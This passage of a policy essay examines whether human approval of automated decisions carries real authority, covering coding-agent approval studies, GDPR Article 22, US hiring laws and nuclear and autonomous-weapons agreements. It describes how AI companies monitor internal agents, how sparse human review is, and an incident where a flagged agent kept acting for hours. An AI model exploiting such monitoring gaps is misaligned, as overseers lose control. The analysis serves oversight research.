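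Anthropic then paid for a study that, unlike the example, included a known error. In the study, 1,053 testers worked on a coding task, and partway through each session the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

If users caught 13.6 per cent of the 50 wrong recommendations in the example, they would stop about 7, which is more than the 1.5 that random rejection would stop but far fewer than 25. After 50 requests, they would do only slightly better than chance.

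The testers knew they were being evaluated, though not for what, and worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. People guarding their own files might look harder, or less hard because they don't expect to be watched. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it used the study to justify replacing most of these requests with "auto mode", in which a second program checks each action and blocks those it judges risky. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found it easy to believe that people stop reading such requests, but he wanted more independent confirmation of the company's security claims and noted that auto mode missed 11 per cent of the dangerous commands.

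Anthropic reported that the automatic check blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, including 800 that the tester had approved. The testers refused only 6 that the check would have let through. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, so human approval would have added protection for about 0.6 per cent of them all. This resembles the second welfare office in Aghion and Tirole's model, where the officer kept her formal authority but seldom changed the result.

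Users had been giving up the approval requirement voluntarily. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips approval requests, and 62 per cent of users had used that mode or told the program not to ask again about shell commands. Learn Anthropic's *Measuring agent autonomy* summarises an earlier Anthropic study in which new users let the program approve all its own actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the program more often, in 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users.

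These users were moving from an approval requirement to something like a veto window, which Baum and Laux treat as a difference in kind. They stepped in more often than beginners did, so they hadn't necessarily become careless. But an interruption may correct a mistake or just add an instruction, and the counts don't measure how many harmful actions the users missed. Anthropic also cautions, in a passage reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that some of the change may only reflect people adjusting the settings to suit themselves, because the default was to ask about every action.

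The most encouraging figure is that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code proposes for whole tasks, thirteen times the rate at which they reject single actions. A rejected plan isn't always a bad one, since the user may just want something different. But the same people who click through fifty commands apparently do make decisions when they can answer the question. They know what they want the program to build, and plans come up rarely enough to be worth reading.

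### When a yes carries real authority

A person who must approve a recommendation has real authority when their answer depends on the merits of the case, so that they would usually stop a bad recommendation and let a good one through. Chanda's physicians and Cigna's doctors both formally made the final decision, but by this measure the physicians had a good deal of authority and Cigna's doctors, if the reporting is right, had almost none.

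The physicians were experts, could answer the question without the machine, and had no quota. Cigna's doctors had 1.2 seconds per case and a monthly scorecard. The paid testers had time and presumably knew something about programming, yet most of them missed a dangerous command among dozens of harmless ones. This suggests that expertise and time aren't enough when errors are rare and the requests keep coming. Limiting the number of approvals would address that problem, and so would grouping small actions into one decision that a person can understand. Grouping is also risky, as the forty buildings approved with one click show, because a group may hide the one case that should have been refused.

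So Green was right to distrust policies that merely require a person's approval, but the evidence doesn't support the view that approvers can never do the job. How well they do it seems to depend mostly on their working conditions.

### Planting errors in grave decisions

None of these studies tested people who were deciding whether to kill someone or launch a nuclear weapon. Commanders may defer less readily than people answering trick questions or doing coding tasks, because they know how much harm a mistake could do, or more readily, because they can be tired, frightened and under orders to hurry.

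An army could find out more by planting errors in realistic exercises. Officers would review simulated targets for full shifts at a wartime pace, and a small share of the recommendations would contain mistakes that real ones have contained, such as relying on an old address or a shared name. Researchers would randomly assign officers to see the recommendation first, to record their own judgement first, or to work under a cap on the number of targets per shift. They would count the errors officers stopped and the sound recommendations they rejected, and compare both counts with those of a second program reviewing the recommendations by itself.

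Such a study takes many hours of work when errors are rare. Suppose the researchers want an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a catch rate of 50 per cent from one of 30 per cent, by the usual statistical standard. Each group would then need to face about 93 planted errors. If one recommendation in a hundred is wrong, each group would have to review about 9,300 recommendations. At five minutes each, this would take 775 hours, or about a week's work for twenty officers. In practice the researchers would need more officers, because they learn less from several errors shown to one person than from the same number shown to different people.

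A welfare office could run the test during ordinary work, using invented claimants so that nobody lost money. An army would have to rely on exercises, and officers may behave differently when they know that no one will die. The army could reduce this problem by planting errors in its routine peacetime reviews of possible targets, where no strike would follow and the officers wouldn't know which files were false.

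If officers caught most of the errors under conditions an army could maintain in a war, requiring their approval under those conditions would be worth defending as a protection against mistakes. If they caught few errors under any conditions, defenders of the requirement would have to argue that a human should decide even when she barely improves accuracy, perhaps because someone must be accountable for the deaths.

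## Whether an outsider can tell that a person decided

An army that planted errors in its exercises would learn how well its officers review targets, but a foreign government or a newspaper would have to trust the army's account of the results. A taboo needs an *outside check*, a way for someone who doesn't run the system to find out whether anyone crossed the line, because people can't condemn a breach they never hear about. Some laws already treat a decision differently if a human took part in it, so regulators and judges have some practice at checking whether one did.

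### Article 22 and the nominal human

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs what organisations may do with personal data. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and protects the person's interests, or if the person has explicitly agreed to it. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must still let the person ask for a human to step in, give their side and challenge the decision. It must also tell people that it makes such decisions and explain the logic involved.

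Nearly all of this depends on the word "solely". If the welfare office has an officer approve the software's decisions, it can argue that Article 22 doesn't apply, so it needs no exception and owes the claimant none of these extra rights. This need not add much expense, since an officer who spends five seconds on each file can approve 720 refusals an hour. Baum and Laux note that people widely read Article 22 as requiring a human in the loop, and this officer would qualify under their own definition of the term.

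European regulators anticipated this in joint guidelines from 2018, which say that an organisation can't escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in April 2023, in a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court thought, on the evidence Uber had given, that their part was little more than symbolic. So an outsider can sometimes tell whether a person decided, but these outsiders were judges, who could hold it against Uber that it hadn't explained what its reviewers did.

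### When the score is the decision

SCHUFA is a private German company that estimates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but called the details a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

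The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) disagreed. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) divides Article 22 into three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must affect the person significantly. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. SCHUFA's computers produced the score automatically, which satisfied the second condition. For the third, the judges relied on a German court's finding that a bank refused the loan "in almost all cases" when the score was too low. Because the score played a "determining role", the judges concluded that producing it was already a decision.

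This ruling weakens the bank's incentive to hire someone to approve decisions in name only. A clerk may sign every refusal, but she does so after the decision that counts. The judges warned that if they treated the score as only preparation, organisations could get round Article 22. In that case, OQ would also have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because the bank generally doesn't know how SCHUFA works out a score, and SCHUFA wouldn't have had to explain it.

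An approval requirement draws the line at the last act before the refusal goes out. The CJEU drew it at the point where someone or something had effectively settled the outcome. That is much closer to real authority and to what people care about, but it turns a yes-or-no question into one of degree. The court didn't say how heavily a lender must rely on a score for it to count as a decision. As a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the score counts as one because of a factual finding about how banks behave.

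Suppose SCHUFA sells the same score to two banks. The first refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores. The second also looks at their salaries and savings, and refuses 60. The score would probably count as a decision at the first bank and only as advice at the second, although SCHUFA did the same thing for both. The rule may also apply to a bank whose clerks read every file carefully and nearly always agree with a very accurate score.

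The CJEU's approach has an advantage for an outsider, though, because a regulator can count refusals without watching anyone work. Refusals are also harder to fake than clicks. To cut its refusals from 98 to 80 per 100 low-scoring applicants, the first bank would have to lend to 18 people it expects not to repay. If it lost an average of €2,000 on each, looking independent would cost it €36,000.

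The judgment also helps outsiders in other ways. The CJEU called Article 22 a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can break it even if no individual complains. The court also repeated that an organisation must be able to demonstrate that it follows the GDPR's principles, so a bank can't simply leave it to critics to prove that nobody read the file.

The judges stressed that three parties were involved: the applicant, the bank and the company that sold the score. When a welfare office runs its own software and employs its own approver, there are only two, the office and the claimant. The same reasoning could apply there, but the judgment doesn't settle whether it does.

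The text of Article 22 could also change, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending it in the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU rules on data. One amendment would clarify that an organisation may automate a decision that meets Article 22's conditions even if a human could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, warned that automated decisions could become the default for jobs and credit, with human intervention "reduced to a formal rather than meaningful safeguard". The Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, seems to have backed away from the changes to Article 22, since EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that an early compromise text dropped them.

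The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026. Neither The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* nor Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists a change to Article 22 among the Council's amendments. This suggests the changes stayed out of the Council's position, though either source may have omitted them. In late November, negotiators were still waiting for the European Parliament to adopt its position, so the existing Article 22 remains in force.

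### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since rewritten this part of it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision rests solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision came from profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. A minister can also specify by regulation kinds of case that do or don't count as meaningful involvement.

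An officer who approves a file every five seconds should fail this test, and lawyers no longer need to interpret "solely" broadly to reach that conclusion. But "meaningful" is a standard rather than a bright-line rule, so an inspector would have to examine the officer's powers, training and workload before applying it.

Parliament also loosened the rules on significant decisions made entirely by machine. British organisations used to need one of the three exceptions to make them. Now they generally may, as long as they tell the person about the decision and let them respond, ask for a human and contest it. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, so they would still protect the man whose claim for disability benefit includes his medical history. In other cases, an office loses fairly little by admitting that no human decided. It has less reason to pretend, which may make its records more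 accurate. It also has less reason to feel the shame that a taboo would depend on.

### Hiring in New York, firing in California

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. It covers software that employers use to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" in hiring and promotion. Employers must have an independent auditor test the software for bias every year, and they must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

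"Substantially assist" could have covered most software that ranks applicants. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection narrowed the phrase in its rules to cases where the employer relies on the software's score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion that came from other factors, including a human's judgement.

The employer chooses the weights under these rules, and even precise weights can mislead. Suppose a company ranks applicants by giving 60 per cent of the weight to an interview and 40 per cent to a software score, both out of ten. The law doesn't apply, because the interview has more weight. But if the interviewer gives everyone a seven or an eight, the interview can separate two applicants by at most 0.6 points (0.6 × 1). If the software's scores run from one to ten, the software can separate them by up to 3.6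 points (0.4 × 9). The software then determines most of the ranking, while the company truthfully reports that it gives human judgement more weight.

Outsiders have had trouble finding out who follows the law. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 bias audits and 13 notices to candidates. They couldn't conclude that the other employers had broken the law, because each employer decides for itself whether its software falls under the definition, and has nothing to publish if it decides the software doesn't. An employer that posted nothing might not use such software, might really leave the decisions to humans, or might be ignoring the law.

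The city did little better, as a December 2025 audit of the department's enforcement by the New York State Comptroller showed. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The department had also received only two complaints in about two years, which isn't surprising, since rejected applicants seldom know whether a person or software made the decision.

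California has taken two approaches to the same problem. Its civil-rights regulations, in force since October 2025, apply anti-discrimination law to any automated system that makes an employment decision or "facilitates" a human one, and require employers to keep the related records for four years. They apply whether or not a human approved the decision, so nobody has to prove whether one did. The state's privacy regulations do depend on human involvement, and they define it. The reviewer must know how to interpret the software's output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Without such a reviewer, a business that uses the software for significant decisions, such as those on jobs, loans or housing, has further duties from January 2027. An earlier draft would also have covered software that "substantially facilitates" a human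 decision, but the privacy agency removed that phrase, much as New York had narrowed its own.

In September 2026 California also banned employers from leaving the decision to fire someone to AI alone. As with "solely", a lot depends on whether one manager's click means the AI didn't act alone. If it does, an employer can keep its software and have a manager approve its decisions. But a law on firing has one advantage over a law on hiring, because a fired worker knows what happened to her and who did it, and may well hire a lawyer.

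| Rule | When it applies | What an inspector could look at | How a rubber stamp fares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 22, read literally | Software decides alone | Whether a human signed | It passes |
| Article 22 after the SCHUFA judgment | Lenders rely heavily on an automated score | How often a low score led to a refusal | It makes no difference |
| UK Act of 2025 | No meaningful human involvement | The reviewer's powers, training, time and records | It should fail, but the decision may still be legal |
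| New York City's Local Law 144 | The score stands alone, outweighs every other factor or overrules them | The employer's criteria and weights; published audits and notices | It should count as relying on the score alone, if anyone finds out |
| California's civil-rights regulations | Software makes or facilitates an employment decision | Four years of records | It makes no difference |
| California's privacy regulations | No reviewer who understands, analyses and can change the result | Training, authority and what the reviewer read | It should fail, if anyone can show what she read |
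| California's ban on AI-only firing | AI alone decides to fire someone | The software's output and the manager's reasons | It depends on whether a click is enough |

The rules under which a rubber stamp makes no difference are the easiest for an outsider to apply, because nobody has to find out what the reviewer was thinking. Of the two in the table, the SCHUFA judgment uses a test based on results, and California's civil-rights regulations cover machine advice whether or not a human follows it. Neither helps much with a taboo on machines having the last word, since that taboo has to distinguish a human decision from a machine's.

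### The same launcher with a different setting

Suppose two countries own the same model of missile launcher. In one country, the launcher displays a target and fires only if an officer presses "yes" (an approval requirement). In the other, it fires after ten seconds unless an officer presses "no" (a veto window). The only difference between the launchers is a software setting, so the trucks, missiles and crews look identical in a satellite photograph.

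Scharre and Lamberth describe a more general version of this problem. A "smart" bomb or missile can look just like a "dumb" one, because nobody can see from outside what its software does. They were writing about the machine's abilities, but the operator's role is probably even harder to see. A missile may need extra sensors to recognise targets, while removing the need for approval requires no such addition.

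Governments could let foreign inspectors examine the software. Inspectors might then learn a weapon's weaknesses, a familiar problem in arms control that governments have sometimes accepted. The greater problem is that a country could change the software after the inspectors left. Scharre and Lamberth observe that spreading a software update is far quicker and easier than building new missiles or enrichment plants. A government could require human approval throughout peacetime and remove the requirement from every launcher on the first night of a war.

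Until someone solves this, Scharre and Lamberth consider inspections a weak solution. They mention two possible remedies, monitoring the software continuously or building the restriction into the hardware. A hardware restriction requiring human approval might be a firing circuit that closes only when someone turns a key. An inspector could confirm that the launcher needs the key, but not that the person turning it has looked at the target.

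They also suggest limiting things that rivals can see. If governments fear swarms of small autonomous drones, they could ban all small armed drones, including the ones that humans steer. Cold War treaties similarly banned whole classes of missile, because a ban on only the nuclear-armed ones would have been harder to verify. The drawback for a taboo on machine decisions is that such a ban applies no matter who decides, so it would forbid even a drone whose pilot chose each target carefully.

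A third option is to regulate how machines behave, for instance how close an uncrewed ship may come to other vessels. A machine's speed could reveal that no human made the decision. If a battery picks out a new target and fires within a fifth of a second, no officer weighed that shot. But if it takes twenty seconds, an officer may have considered the shot carefully or approved it without much thought, or a programmer may have added a delay. Scharre and Lamberth's last option, restricting the chips that AI needs, could keep some abilities away from some armies but wouldn't show who gave an order.

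They also point out that a rival probably couldn't observe limits on AI in nuclear command and control, where many people most want a human to decide. Some arms treaties, such as the 1970s agreements on long-range missiles, have lasted without inspectors because each side could see enough by satellite. Rivals have no comparable way to check whether an officer is paying attention, so in the earlier calculation about rivals who hold back, the chance of detecting a breach might be very low. Outsiders would most likely learn of a breach because somebody talked, as the six Israeli officers did about Lavender.

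### Who reviews the agents at AI companies

AI companies now use their own systems to help build the next ones. Some of these systems are *agents*, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, and a company may run tens of thousands of them at once. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of this work still involves a human. The paper comes from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour.

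They divide what companies can hand over into three parts:

- *Execution* is doing the research work, such as writing code and preparing training data.
- *Review* is checking that work and watching the agents for harmful behaviour.
- *Decision-making* covers choosing what to research, and authorising steps that would be serious or hard to reverse if they were wrong, such as releasing a model or starting a costly training run.

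On their account, companies have handed AI nearly all of the execution and a rapidly growing share of the review. Decision-making has shifted to AI the least, and senior staff still authorise the major steps.

The division is useful because people can hand some parts of a decision to AI and keep others. A chief executive may personally approve every release, as a taboo would require, but rely on safety tests that AI agents designed, ran and summarised. This resembles the president choosing from a list of strike options that software had ranked.

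They estimate that humans review less than 0.01 per cent of what the agents do. For Anthropic, they calculated this from three figures the company had published. Automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, which is one or two in every thousand, so there must be between 50 and 100 million transcripts a week. Humans review about 50 of them, or at most one in a million. OpenAI's reporting implies that humans review between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 of its coding agents' sessions.

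These numbers are less damning than they look. They count reviews by dedicated safety staff but not by programmers who read the code their agents have written, and the figures for Anthropic cover only its most-used internal platform. Reviewing a tiny share of transcripts could also be enough if the monitors picked out the right ones, but nobody outside the companies knows whether they do. According to Pistillo and his co-authors, neither company has published a test of how well its human reviewers catch problems in the transcripts they receive.

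They propose three things that companies should disclose about authorisation:

- A list of decisions that the company will never leave to an AI, which might include large training runs, releases and shutting down agents.
- The share of deliberately flawed proposals from agents that the humans responsible for those decisions reject.
- Every instance in which an agent made one of the reserved decisions anyway.

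The list would give the public something definite to hold a company to, but there is no such list at present. Anthropic has told investors that it is considering human approval for "certain decisions" but hasn't named them. The second measure guards against a human approving everything on the list without thinking. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people's AI agents had secretly been told to favour one option, and people chose that option 86 per cent of the time. How alarming that is depends on how often they would have chosen it anyway.

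Planting flawed proposals also has a precedent in American medical laboratories, which must process samples whose results the examiner knows and the laboratory doesn't. Laboratories that do badly face sanctions. But a laboratory handles thousands of similar samples, while a company may decide on a major release only a few times a year. A chief executive who sees five real proposals a year would notice twenty strange extra ones. If the company planted only one a year, it would need decades to estimate how often she catches them. The method therefore suits frequent decisions better than the rare, grave ones that a taboo would protect. A company could partly solve this by testing the staff who prepare the decision, since they handle many smaller questions.

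They propose a similar test for review, along with a measure of how long humans take to respond. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours, and the agent was free to act throughout. If a large incident produced 5,000 flags and reviewers kept to 50 a week, they would need 100 weeks to review them all, although they would presumably work faster in an emergency.

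Much of this depends on companies reporting honestly. Pistillo and his co-authors want independent assessors to check the reports, and they give an example of why voluntary access isn't enough. They describe a study of Anthropic by the research organisation METR as the most extensive independent assessment so far, but the published version left out most of the decisive evidence, and a planned check of how much computing power went to safety was dropped partway through. Apollo has some interest in more such tests because it tests companies' monitoring systems itself, but that doesn't change what the METR study lacked.

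### Evidence that people could act on

An outsider who wants to know whether a human decided can look for five kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it can show | How an organisation could defeat it | Could it support public condemnation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | Who approved what, and what was on the screen | Record a click that means nothing | Only if they show that nobody approved |
| Time stamps | That nobody had time to read the case | Add a delay before the button works | Yes, when the times are absurdly short |
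| Override rates | How often the human said no | Reject a few cases at random | Rarely |
| Planted errors | How often the human notices a mistake | Warn staff, or choose easy errors | Yes, if an outsider ran the test |
| Inspection | Whether the system can act without a human | Change the software afterwards | Yes, if inspectors find such a setting in use |

Override rates are the easiest figure to publish but the least informative, because careful and careless officers can have the same rate. A rate of exactly zero over 100,000 cases would be suspicious, but a manager could easily avoid it by having officers override a few cases.

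Time stamps are much better evidence, because an average like Cigna's 1.2 seconds has no innocent explanation. However, they can only show that an officer didn't read a file. Two minutes on a file doesn't show that she read it, and once managers know that outsiders check the times, they can lock the "approve" button for two minutes while she does something else.

An inspector can catch her by slipping false files into the office's ordinary work. If she stops 60 out of 100, her true catch rate is probably between about 50 and 70 per cent. It is harder to base a public accusation on that result, because no natural pass mark separates a human who decides from one who doesn't. Most people would condemn an office that caught 3 errors in 100, but they would disagree about one that caught 60. A government could set a minimum, such as half, but the number would be arbitrary.

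Time stamps are easy to collect and would expose the worst cases, while planted errors would show whether an office with plausible review times was actually checking. Both depend on logs that the office can't rewrite later, for example because it sends a copy to the regulator every night.

Getting access to the records is often the hardest part. The Cigna figures came from internal documents that the company hadn't meant to publish. Whenever an organisation claims that a human decided, a law could require it to keep these records and hand them over on request, and could treat a missing record as a breach. This rule would be much clearer than one requiring "meaningful human involvement", because an inspector can easily check whether the records exist. It would have to apply to everyone who uses such software for grave decisions, whether or not they think the software influences them. Otherwise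 it would fail as New York's law did when employers judged for themselves whether it covered them.

A court can impose that duty on a welfare office or an insurer, and a legislature could impose it on an AI company. But an army won't send its targeting logs to an enemy or let the enemy plant false targets in its system. The army's own parliament or military courts could see the logs, so citizens might be able to hold their army to the line even if rival governments could not do the same to each other.

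## Whether governments and companies are settling on the same line

Rivals who can't see each other's targeting logs can still hold back if each knows where the other thinks the limit is. In Schelling's example, two commanders avoided a battle because both saw the same river on the map and took it as the boundary. If one had chosen the main channel and the other a tributary, their troops would have met in between, each side sure that the other had gone too far.

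Most governments with nuclear weapons now say that humans should control their use. Governments that disagree about autonomous weapons have accepted a text that calls for human judgment, and AI companies have written similar limits into their terms. These statements can support a taboo only if these governments and companies have roughly the same limit in mind.

### Seven governments on nuclear weapons

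The Arms Control Association has collected statements from seven nuclear-armed states, but lists none from Israel or North Korea. The table quotes the words that set the scope of each promise, with a rough judgement of what they cover. The Russian wording is an unofficial machine translation.

| Who and when | Key wording | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, June 2022 | "Human political control of our nuclear weapons" | Who is in charge, but no particular step |
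| US, Britain and France, August 2022 | Human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on use | Advice and execution |
| US and China (Biden and Xi), November 2024 | Human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision |
| US Congress, section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025 | AI should not compromise "positive human actions in execution" of the president's decisions | Execution |
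| China, November 2025 | Humans take "ultimate responsibility"; "all relevant weapons systems" stay under human control | Responsibility and the weapons themselves |
| India, February 2026 | "Decisions regarding nuclear weapons" remain under human control | Decisions, perhaps including some before a launch |
| US, May 2026 | A human in the loop "in all cases" for "informing and executing" the president's decisions | Advice and execution |
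| Russia, 2026 | Human involvement and judgment "play a decisive role" | Everything nuclear, but only to a degree |
| Pakistan, in a statement to the UN | "Meaningful human control" over decisions on use | The decision, judged by a standard |

All seven governments would probably agree that a machine must not decide by itself to start a nuclear war. In Schelling's proposed test, where people win a prize only if they all write down the same limit, "a human decides whether to launch" would be a good guess. But the governments' statements are weaker evidence than such a test, because the governments didn't write them independently. Three governments wrote one text together, and the United States and China agreed on another. Pakistan also endorsed a 2024 summit document that repeats the "informing and executing" formula.

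The American wording has changed slightly. In October 2022 the Biden administration promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions. The Trump administration's report to the 2026 conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty adds "in all cases" but drops "all actions critical to". Read literally, the new version requires a human somewhere in the process that informs the president, rather than at every critical step. It may still be only a reaffirmation, which is how the Arms Control Association treats it.

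Both versions also cover the decision to stop using nuclear weapons, so a program that called off a nuclear strike by itself would break the American promise. Nowak's one-way rule for aid agencies, by contrast, gives a machine more freedom to spare people than to harm them.

A literal reading of three of the wordings shows how differently they treat the same software.

| Use of software | "The decision to use" (2024) | "Informing and executing" (2022) | "Positive human actions in execution" (section 1638) |
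|---|---|---|---|
| It classifies a flash of heat as a missile, and an officer checks before passing the warning on | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| It sends the warning straight to the president | Allowed | Forbidden, if the warning is "critical" | Allowed |
| It ranks the strike options, and a planner glances at the list | Allowed | Allowed, unless a glance is too little "control" | Allowed |
| After the president decides, it sends the orders and launches without a crew | Probably allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
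| It launches after ten minutes unless the president cancels | Unclear | Probably forbidden | Forbidden |

Of the three, only the 2022 text restricts decision support, and it doesn't ban any particular tool. It requires humans to take part in the critical steps, so most of what Shanahan expects AI to do in the background of nuclear command could continue. The Biden–Xi statement doesn't cover any of the steps before the decision. It also doesn't settle whether a president has "control over the decision" if she can cancel a launch but doesn't have to order it.

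Congress chose narrower words that are easier to apply. Silence can't be a "positive" action, so section 1638 excludes a veto window, much as Baum and Laux's gate does. But the section applies only to carrying out the president's decisions, and it is one country's statement of policy. Rival governments have not agreed to its wording, which is the plainest in the table.

The Arms Control Association calls the overall result a "broad but loose consensus". It says the major nuclear powers have not agreed on definitions of how they may use AI in nuclear operations, and are not discussing how to implement or enforce the principle.

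### How the same governments voted at the UN

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly demanded that governments keep human control and oversight over nuclear command, control and communications systems. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025), 118 states voted for the resolution, 9 voted against and 44 abstained. Six of the world's nine nuclear-armed states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea) voted against it. The other three, China, India and Pakistan, did not.

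Britain, France and the United States had already promised much of this in 2022, so their votes look odd. They may have objected to the scope, because the resolution covers whole communications systems as well as the actions critical to a decision. It also applies "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons", a goal on which these governments disagree with most others. Or they may prefer to interpret their own promise rather than let others decide what a demand requires of them. The vote is poor evidence that any of the six wants a machine to launch its missiles, though a rival that already distrusted them could easily take it that way.

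The United States has also changed its position on military AI more generally. In 2024, only North Korea and Russia voted against a resolution on the subject in committee, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. When the Assembly voted on the next year's text, 167 states voted in favour, but the United States, Israel and Burundi joined North Korea and Russia in voting against it.

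India's position has been steadier. In October 2026 its delegate told a UN debate that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). The Biden–Xi statement covers the same decision in almost the same words, so India's position adds a little to the case that the decision to launch is the point on which governments can agree.

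### What the experts agreed on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose protocols include the 1980 rules on mines and the ban on blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so one government can block what all the others want.

From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts drafted elements of a possible agreement that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. An intermediate draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), defined a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The draft would have banned the use of any such weapon that is inherently indiscriminate, or whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the laws of war require.

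Armies could use other autonomous weapons as long as they kept "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The draft listed ways to do this:

- A human assesses the legal obligations, within a responsible chain of command.
- Commanders limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks.
- The weapon can't significantly change its own mission without a human.
- Someone can switch it off in time, or it disables or destroys itself.

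Under this approach, the rules cover weapons that work without human intervention but don't ban them for that reason alone. A missile that picks its own target counts as autonomous, but an army may still fire it if it meets the conditions. A taboo on machines choosing whom to kill would forbid much of what the draft only regulates.

The definition is the most precise part of the final text that the experts adopted early on 5 September 2026. Before the adoption, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put on record how the group understood it. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the definition covers systems based on what they can do, not the purpose they were designed for. A system falls outside it when attacking a specific group of targets that the people planning or carrying out the attack have "themselves determined", but inside it if they name only a class of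 targets and the system decides which members to hit.

On the chair's reading, a missile is not autonomous if a commander has found three trucks and orders it to destroy them, but it is if she orders it to find and destroy any tank in the valley. The definition is less clear about the forty buildings that an operator approved with one click. She approved specific buildings, but software had found them, so people could disagree about whether she determined the targets herself.

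To reach consensus, the experts also removed references to the design and development of weapons, to ethical considerations, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening provisions that many states supported. It still considers the final text good enough to start treaty negotiations, partly because the text affirms the need for human control and judgment.

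A paragraph cut from an earlier draft shows how hard it is to write a clear rule by consensus. It covered making and transferring weapons that can't comply with the law. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the final week, In den Bosch explains that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty. He thought "should" might dilute duties that states already had, so he removed the paragraph and left the subject for possible future negotiations.

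### "Control and human judgment"

The experts also argued about word order. The draft's phrase "human judgement and control" became "control and human judgment", and several governments cared a great deal about the difference. Another transcript from that week, also titled *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (United Nations, 2026), records their reasons.

Israel wanted the change because the old phrase, taken as a single concept, could be read to mean that a human must control the weapon while it operates. It argued that humans can exercise judgment earlier, when they design the system, plan the mission or switch the weapon on. Britain said human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an army needs, and that the essential thing is human judgment in applying the law. Greece, Canada and Panama preferred the original order but could accept the new one.

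Singapore objected to a separate proposal that would have kept humans able to act on their judgment throughout the operation. An air-defence system may have seconds to stop an incoming missile, and Singapore doubted that anyone could usefully intervene in that time. This argument is good for missile defence but much less persuasive for a drone that searches for people over several hours, because someone has plenty of time to look at a picture and say yes or no.

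The Red Cross doesn't demand approval for each target either. Its delegate said that the laws of war require humans to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. A commander could do this by sending a weapon into an empty stretch of sea for ten minutes to attack warships. Bangladesh worried that wording that let people exercise control "directly or indirectly" would make their involvement merely remote or procedural.

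The adopted text kept the idea of indirect control, judging by how Italy described it a week later at a meeting to prepare for the November conference. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* covers that meeting, where France said the group still had to work out limits on a system changing its own mission. Türkiye had already put on record its view that the references to control create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control.

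Two governments can both accept "control and human judgment" while one requires an officer to approve every target and the other requires only that an officer choose the area and switch the weapon on. If the first government discovers what the second is doing, it may conclude that the second is cheating, even though the second believes it has kept its word.

The earlier calculation about rivals, which used invented values, illustrates how much damage this can do. With a one-in-ten chance of a false accusation per period, deterring cheating required a detection rate of about 0.52. If different readings of "control" raise that chance to two in ten, the required rate rises to about 0.82. At three in ten, even certain detection isn't enough, because restraint will probably collapse soon whatever anyone does. An ambiguous agreement between distrustful rivals could therefore be worse than one that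 covers less but means the same to both.

### Why Russia and the United States resist a treaty

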